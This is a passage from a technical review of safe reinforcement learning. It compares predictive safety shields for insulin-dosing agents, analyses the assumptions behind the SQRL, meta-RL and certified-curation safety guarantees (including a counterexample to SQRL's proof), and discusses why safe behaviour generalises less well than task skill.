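| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
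| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met the study's safety target of 80% on the training patients, but none met it on new patients. The eighth, PCPO, did badly on both. Training on one patient is a severe test because the agent never sees how patients differ. Satisfying a constraint in training is therefore poor evidence that an agent will satisfy it on other patients, though these results don't show how large the gap would be after training on many patients.

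The shield uses a glucose forecast instead of a safety critic. It predicts the patient's glucose curve for each action the policy is likely to choose, and lowers the probability of an action if the curve goes too low or too high. The limits for safe glucose are the same for everyone, so only the forecast has to adapt. The forecasting model combines several learned patterns of glucose dynamics and adjusts the mix to fit the new patient's recent readings, without retraining. The policies' weights stayed fixed, so the shield had an advantage in information as well as in method.

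How much the shield recovered depended on the policy. Averaged over the three conditions, CPO and PPO-Lag with the shield kept glucose in range about 87% of the time, roughly the same as on their training patients. FOCOPS and CUP stayed 8 to 10 points below their training level. The gains of 13 to 14 points that Kwon and colleagues highlight for CPO and PPO-Lag apply only to type 2 patients with a pump. In patients without a pump, the shield made glucose fluctuate more under PPO-Lag, although time in range increased.

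The shield did so little for PCPO because it can only choose among actions that the policy already considers likely. A simpler shield with fixed rules sometimes did better with weak policies like PCPO, but with most other policies it was often worse than no shield. The simpler shield's large insulin corrections overshot, the low glucose then triggered a meal, and the patient's glucose swung from one extreme to the other.

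The predictive shield also raised false alarms. Near the lower limit, small forecast errors made it repeatedly recommend sugar, so Kwon and colleagues switched off the forecast check between 60 and 80 mg/dL and left those decisions to the policy. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and gives carbohydrates. But low blood glucose begins at 70, so the forecast check is off between 60 and 70, when the patient is already in danger.

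The forecasts can also fail after an event that doesn't show in recent readings, such as acute stress or an unreported meal. The shield doesn't estimate its epistemic uncertainty, so it gives a forecast made just after such a meal the same weight as any other.

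## What safety guarantees are possible?

A safety guarantee is a proof that violations stay below some limit if certain assumptions hold. For a learned risk measure, those assumptions tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, where the agent most needs protection. Srinivasan and colleagues proved a guarantee for SQRL in 2020. Later guarantees rely on weaker assumptions about the critic, but they require extensive simulation or cover something other than the agent's behaviour.

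### SQRL's theorem

SQRL trains a critic on a practice task, then uses it to mask risky actions while the agent learns a new task. According to the theorem, every masked policy that the agent uses along the way satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t}\,c_t\Big] \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}},$$

so its discounted probability of a violation never exceeds the risk threshold. This would protect the agent throughout learning, not just at the end. The proof rests on four assumptions:

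- The critic gives the true risk of every state and action in its experience.
- An action either cannot lead directly to a given unsafe state, or does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The practice data cover every state and action that the agent meets on the new task.
- Every safe state has at least one action that can lead to another safe state.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose a masked policy violates the constraint too often. Then at some point it must take an action that can lead directly to an unsafe state. By assumption, that action does so with probability above the threshold. An exact critic would give it a risk above the threshold, so the mask would have blocked it.

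If this argument were sound, it would prove more than the theorem claims, because an agent that never takes an action that can lead directly to an unsafe state has no accidents. The argument depends mostly on the assumption about probabilities, which leaves no small risks for the agent to accept.

However, the proof has a gap because it needs the discounted probability to exceed the threshold, and the assumption only covers the undiscounted one. Suppose SQRL uses its usual settings, a risk discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, and a robot walks along a ledge where each step has a 12% chance of causing a fall. During practice, the robot always took one such step and then moved away from the edge. The step's exact discounted risk is therefore $0.7 \times 0.12 = 0.084$, so the mask allows it. On the new task, the robot keeps walking along the ledge. SQRL doesn't update the critic at this stage,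 so the mask allows every step. The robot's discounted risk is now 0.22, more than twice the threshold, and it has a 72% chance of falling within ten steps.

All four assumptions hold in this example. The gap would close only if the probability of a direct fall were zero or above $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}/\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, which is about 0.143 here.

The assumption about safe actions is also too weak. An action that leads to another safe state 1% of the time and to a fall 99% of the time would satisfy it, but the mask would block that action and might leave the robot with no allowed action. The proof works only if every safe state has an action whose risk is below the threshold.

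### Which assumptions fail in practice?

Srinivasan and colleagues say they make these assumptions for the analysis, not in their experiments. A neural critic trained on limited data is never exact. Even with unlimited data, SQRL's critic would learn a somewhat different risk from the one in the theorem, because SQRL computes the critic's training targets with the unrestricted policy.

Full coverage conflicts with the purpose of transfer. SQRL's four-legged robot, for example, had to walk faster than it had during practice, which probably required movements it had rarely or never made. The theorem also requires the dynamics to stay the same, although its list of assumptions doesn't mention this, so it doesn't apply to the problem MESA addresses.

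Whether the assumption about probabilities holds depends on the environment, not the critic. Most physical noise varies continuously, so some actions will have a 1% chance of causing a fall. A robot with a 1% chance of falling at every step has a discounted risk of only 0.023 at SQRL's usual discount, far below the threshold. But over an episode of 500 steps, the limit in the four-legged robot's task, its chance of falling is 99%. So keeping the discounted risk within the threshold may not prevent accidents over a long episode, even if the critic is exact.

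The assumption about safe actions can fail for a robot that is too fast to brake, as in SAFER's theorem.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest further study of inputs that are unfamiliar to the critic. SEVI's uncertainty threshold is one attempt to detect failures of the coverage assumption while the robot is running.

### Starting from a policy that is safe everywhere

Safety can be proved without an exact critic if the agent starts from a safe policy and moves away from it only as its measurements allow. Ni and Kamgarpour take this approach in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (January 2026).

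The algorithm trains in simulators, where it can draw as many tasks as it needs from a distribution and query the outcome of any action in any state. The agent then faces an unknown task from the same distribution. In that task, it can only run episodes, and every policy it runs must satisfy the constraint.

The central assumption is that a single policy satisfies the constraint in every task, with a margin of at least $\xi$. For a self-driving car, such a policy would avoid collisions in every task the car might face. The procedure has four steps.

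1. In training, the algorithm samples tasks and reduces them to a smaller set, chosen so that almost any task from the distribution closely resembles one in the set.
2. It learns a nearly optimal policy for each task in the set and one safe policy for all of them. It also records the reward and cost to expect from each.
3. On the new task, the agent starts with the safe policy and picks the policy with the highest expected reward as its candidate.
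4. Before each episode, the agent chooses the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the safe policy otherwise. If the observed reward or cost differs too much from the recorded values, it drops the candidate and tries the next. If they agree for long enough, it raises $\alpha$, eventually to almost 1.

The safety margin determines how fast $\alpha$ can grow. Ni and Kamgarpour write the constraint as a value that must not be negative. Suppose the safe policy has a value of 1 and the worst policy has a value of −10. The mixture has a value of at least $(1-\alpha) - 10\alpha$, which stays at or above zero up to $\alpha = 1/11$. Their formula is more conservative and starts $\alpha$ at about 1/21 if training errors are negligible.

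"Safe" therefore refers to an average over episodes. In about one episode in 21, the agent follows an untested candidate from start to finish, and the margin in the other 20 keeps the average within the limit however badly that episode goes. This may be acceptable for a limit on energy use or wear, but it does little to protect a robot that breaks the first time it falls.

### What the guarantee costs

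By the theorem, with probability at least $1 - 26\delta - 9\delta \ln \mathcal{C}$, every policy the agent runs on the new task satisfies the constraint. The final policy is also nearly optimal. Here $\delta$ is a confidence setting, and $\mathcal{C}$, a measure of task variety, is the smallest number of tasks such that all but a fraction $\delta$ of the task distribution lies close to one of them.

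With $\mathcal{C} = 10$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the agent stays safe with at least 95% probability, but training begins by sampling $\ln^2(\delta)/\delta^2$ tasks, or about 48 million. The constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary, but the guarantee still relies heavily on simulations that take little compute. MESA's tests, by comparison, used between 3 and 25 source environments.

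Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed from the new task is

$$\frac{\mathcal{C}}{\xi^{2}\,\varepsilon^{2}\,(1-\gamma)^{5}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best possible return. Halving either the shortfall or the safety margin at least quadruples the number. Raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by at least 100,000.

The bound for the best comparable method without a training phase has the number of actions times the square of the number of states in place of $\mathcal{C}$, and one more factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Training in simulators therefore helps if the tasks vary little. If they differ in a single parameter, such as friction, $\mathcal{C}$ grows in proportion to the required precision. If many parameters vary independently over wide ranges, $\mathcal{C}$ grows exponentially with their number and the advantage can disappear.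 Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

In their small experiment, an agent has to cross a grid of 49 cells without spending too much time in unsafe ones, and the tasks differ in how often its moves go wrong. On ten new tasks, their algorithm and three alternatives all satisfied the constraint. While learning, their algorithm fell short of the best policy's reward by about half as much as the best alternative did.

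It was easy to find a policy that was safe at every noise level in this grid, because any policy that satisfies the constraint at the highest level also satisfies it at lower ones. Robots with different broken joints can't be ranked this way. The guarantee also excludes faults that the simulator doesn't produce, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave such changes in the distribution to future work.

### Safety at every adaptation step

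*Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, NeurIPS 2025) presented one of the alternatives in the grid test. The method trains a meta-policy under safety constraints, then adapts it to a new task in repeated steps. Xu and Zhu call their guarantee anytime safety because the policy satisfies the constraint after every step, not only after adaptation is complete. Each step also improves the reward.

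A formula gives each adapted policy directly, so the agent doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Meta-training also avoids the second derivatives that full MAML requires. Xu and Zhu report up to 70% faster training and up to 50% faster testing on locomotion and navigation tasks.

As Ni and Kamgarpour point out, the guarantee assumes that the new task is known. A damaged robot that must move to find out which of its motors has failed doesn't meet this condition at the start, when it is most likely to fall.

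### Judging safety by what the agent knows

In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (September 2026), Li, Tang and Azizan include the agent's uncertainty in their definition of safety. They evaluate an action in an information state, which combines the physical state with the probability of each possible task, given everything the agent has observed. These probabilities are called the agent's belief.

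Suppose the robot in the corridor assigns equal probability to a wet floor and a dry one. Driving fast is safe on a dry floor but ends in a crash on a wet one, so it has a 50% chance of staying safe. If the robot first taps the brakes, it observes how the floor responds and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which moves the chance of staying safe at high speed close to 1 or close to 0. If the robot then returns to the same position and speed as before, a critic that takes only those as input would still output 0.5.

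Let $Q_h(s,u)$ be the probability that the agent never violates the constraint after taking action $u$ in information state $s$. It satisfies

$$Q_h(s,u) = g(s)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_h(s')\big],$$

where $g(s)$ is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one, and $V_h(s')$ is the same probability from the next information state. Since $s'$ includes the updated belief, the value takes into account what the agent will learn from an action. Tapping the brakes can be worthwhile just for the information.

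This recursion has a useless solution, because a critic that outputs 0 everywhere satisfies it. Li, Tang and Azizan therefore train with a discounted version,

$$Q_h(s,u) = g(s)\Big((1-\gamma_h) + \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_h(s')\big]\Big),$$

and prove that it has only one solution. They also show what the solution means. It is the probability of staying safe in an episode that ends at random, with a chance of $1-\gamma_h$ after each step.

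Subtracting this value from 1 gives the recursion for the risk measure, so their result also explains the risk discount. At $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$, the risk measure is the probability that a violation occurs before a random ending, which comes four steps later on average.

Exact beliefs take too much computation for a complex robot, so in the practical algorithm a network condenses the agent's recent experience into a few numbers, which the safety critic and both policies receive as extra input. The safety policy takes over when the critic's estimate falls too low, much as in Recovery RL. On a new task, the weights stay fixed and only the condensed experience changes, whereas MESA updates its critic's weights.

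The proofs assume exact values and beliefs. They establish what the critic should learn, but they don't bound how often an agent with trained networks violates the constraint.

Li, Tang and Azizan tested the algorithm on HalfCheetah with a speed limit. In one experiment, the robot had to run forwards or backwards as fast as it could without exceeding a speed of 6. In the other, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 with a limit of 1.5, so about half the targets were above the limit. It trained on 100 targets and was tested on 30 others. Over three runs, the new algorithm had almost no violations and a competitive return. PEARL, a standard meta-learning method, had a high return but many violations. Adding a Lagrangian penalty to PEARL reduced the violations, but not to near zero.

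These experiments hardly test the main idea. Within each experiment, all tasks have the same dynamics and speed limit, and the robot's speed is part of its state. The critic can therefore predict whether an action is safe without a belief about the task. A hidden motor fault, as in MESA's experiments, would have been a much better test.

The comparison also omits Xu and Zhu's method and two similar ones. Li, Tang and Azizan could not get satisfactory performance from them with the amount of experience they allowed, and suggest the methods may need too much data.

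### Certifying the data instead of the agent

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) offers a guarantee for fully offline learning that requires no assumptions about the dynamics or the accuracy of a network. The guarantee applies to the recorded episodes that a policy learns to imitate.

The method needs a person to compare pairs of short clips and decide which looks safer, and to judge whether the total cost exceeded a budget in each of 200 randomly chosen episodes. A network learns a safety score for each state from the comparisons, and an episode's score is the average over its states. The method then selects the episodes that score above a threshold.

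The method uses the 200 labels to choose the threshold. It starts with the strictest option, which selects the top 15% of episodes, and calculates the probability of seeing so few unsafe labels if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the selected episodes were unsafe. If that probability is at most $\delta$, the threshold passes, and the method tests looser thresholds in turn until one fails. If the strictest threshold fails, the method issues no certificate.

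The main settings were $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$. About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes would fall in the top 15%, and the selection would pass if at most four of them were unsafe. The guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\text{certificate issued and unsafe share} > \alpha\big] \le \delta.$$

The guarantee depends only on drawing the 200 episodes at random. An inaccurate score makes the method refuse more often but can't raise the probability of a false certificate above $\delta$. In principle, an engineer could therefore use a safety critic of unknown accuracy to provide the score.

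The guarantee limits false certificates to 10% of random draws, but more than 10% of the certificates issued can still be false. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the random draw 2,000 times in each setting, false certificates appeared in at most 7.8% of the draws, which is within the limit. But on the Ant task, fewer than 1% of the draws produced a certificate, and all of those were false. Haroon and Fleming recommend also estimating how often the method would issue a certificate for the same data.

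### From safe data to a safe policy

The certificate covers the training set, not the policy trained on it. For 8 of the 15 tasks, the table gives the reward and cost of policies that imitated all the episodes, all those within the budget, or those the method selected.

| Task | Cost budget | All episodes | Safe episodes | Selected episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (certified) | 20 | 2,596 / 106 | 2,170 / 3 | 2,124 / 3 |
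| Walker2d (certified) | 20 | 2,698 / 10 | 2,700 / 5 | 2,661 / 1 |
| CarGoal1 (certified) | 25 | 15.59 / 22.44 | 10.12 / 8.98 | 8.45 / 7.85 |
| PointGoal1 (certified) | 25 | 17.46 / 36.94 | 10.44 / 12.60 | 7.19 / 8.70 |
| Hopper | 20 | 993 / 131 | 365 / 18 | 998 / 3 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 7.45 / 50.90 | 1.59 / 19.92 | −0.10 / 14.26 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 120 / 92 | 119 / 37 | 116 / 59 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 42.0 / 158.8 | 36.8 / 44.2 | 35.8 / 87.2 |

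The policies stayed within the budget on 12 of the 15 tasks. Policies that imitated all the safe episodes did so on the same number of tasks, but that approach requires a label for every episode. The method produced a certificate on only four tasks and fell back on a cautious selection without one on the other 11. On two of the four certified tasks, Walker2d and CarGoal1, imitating every episode, safe or unsafe, was already within the budget.

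Safety again reduced reward, especially in navigation. Compared with imitating all the data, the reward fell by 59% on PointGoal1 and by 46% on CarGoal1. On PointButton1, the robot stayed within the budget but achieved nothing.

A policy can be much less safe than its training data. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, yet the policy's cost was almost three times the budget. Policies trained to imitate only safe episodes also exceeded the budget on three tasks. One likely reason is that small imitation errors take the agent into states that the recordings don't show how to handle.

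A certified dataset can also help other algorithms. Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT, the sequence model from the DSRL comparison, on certified selections for the four tasks. The retrained model stayed within the budget in all 36 runs, whereas CDT trained on the full data had exceeded it by nearly 50% on both navigation tasks.

Haroon and Fleming also tested the finished policies directly. A statistical bound on the average cost confirmed that the policy was within the budget on 10 of the 15 tasks in every run. This guarantees something about the policy's behaviour, but someone has to run the policy first and risk accidents. All the labels in the study came from the benchmark's cost function, so how well the method works with human judgments is still unknown.

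### Is safety harder to generalise than skill?

These methods all try to transfer safety from earlier data to new settings. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) argues that safety is inherently harder to transfer than the ability to do the task, because safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way.

Suppose, for example, that a drone has to fly to a goal on the far side of a forbidden zone. If it avoids the zone, moving the goal by a few centimetres can switch its best route from the left side to the right, whereas the route would barely change if it ignored the zone.

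Slutzky and colleagues' theorem concerns disturbances instead of forbidden zones. The state $x$ follows

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t,$$

where $u$ is the action and $w$ is a disturbance. The reward is $-x^{\top}Qx - u^{\top}Ru$, and the matrix $Q$ defines the task by setting how much each kind of deviation matters. For every task, the best controller has the form $u_t = K(Q)\,x_t$. One version, $K_{\text{unsafe}}$, is best when the disturbances are random and average out to zero. The other, $K_{\text{safe}}$, is best against the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

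They compare the two by their Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task:

$$\text{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \ne Q_2} \frac{\lVert K(Q_1) - K(Q_2)\rVert}{\lVert Q_1 - Q_2\rVert}.$$

Under certain technical conditions, the constant for $K_{\text{safe}}$ can be arbitrarily larger than the one for $K_{\text{unsafe}}$. If an agent has learned the right controller for one task and now faces another at a distance of 0.05, a constant of 2 means the right controller for the new task differs by at most 0.1, while a constant of 20 means it can differ by as much as 1. This uncertainty remains even if the agent imitates perfectly on the training tasks.

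A Lipschitz constant describes the worst case, though, so a few unusual tasks can determine it. A large constant makes good generalisation harder to guarantee, but it doesn't prove that a particular agent will fail. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are linear, stable and the same for every task, and that the agent observes the full state.

The experiments go beyond these assumptions. Besides linear systems, Slutzky and colleagues tested a neural network that flies a simulated quadcopter to different locations and a language model that performs customer-management tasks. Each agent learned to imitate either a teacher that respected safety or one that ignored it. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new ones. This comparison measures how closely the agents' actions matched their teachers',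 not how many accidents they had.

The argument applies most directly to policies that must act safely on a new task without further training. When only the reward changes, a safety critic avoids part of the problem, because the agent can learn a new policy while the critic blocks actions that would be dangerous under any policy.

When the dynamics change, the critic has to estimate the new risks from a small dataset. Slutzky and colleagues vary only the reward, so their theorem doesn't show how difficult this is. A small change in the dynamics can change the risk abruptly. A robot that can only just stop in front of a wall has no risk of a collision, but on a slightly more slippery floor it is certain to collide. A few hundred transitions from the new floor may not be enough to tell the two cases apart.
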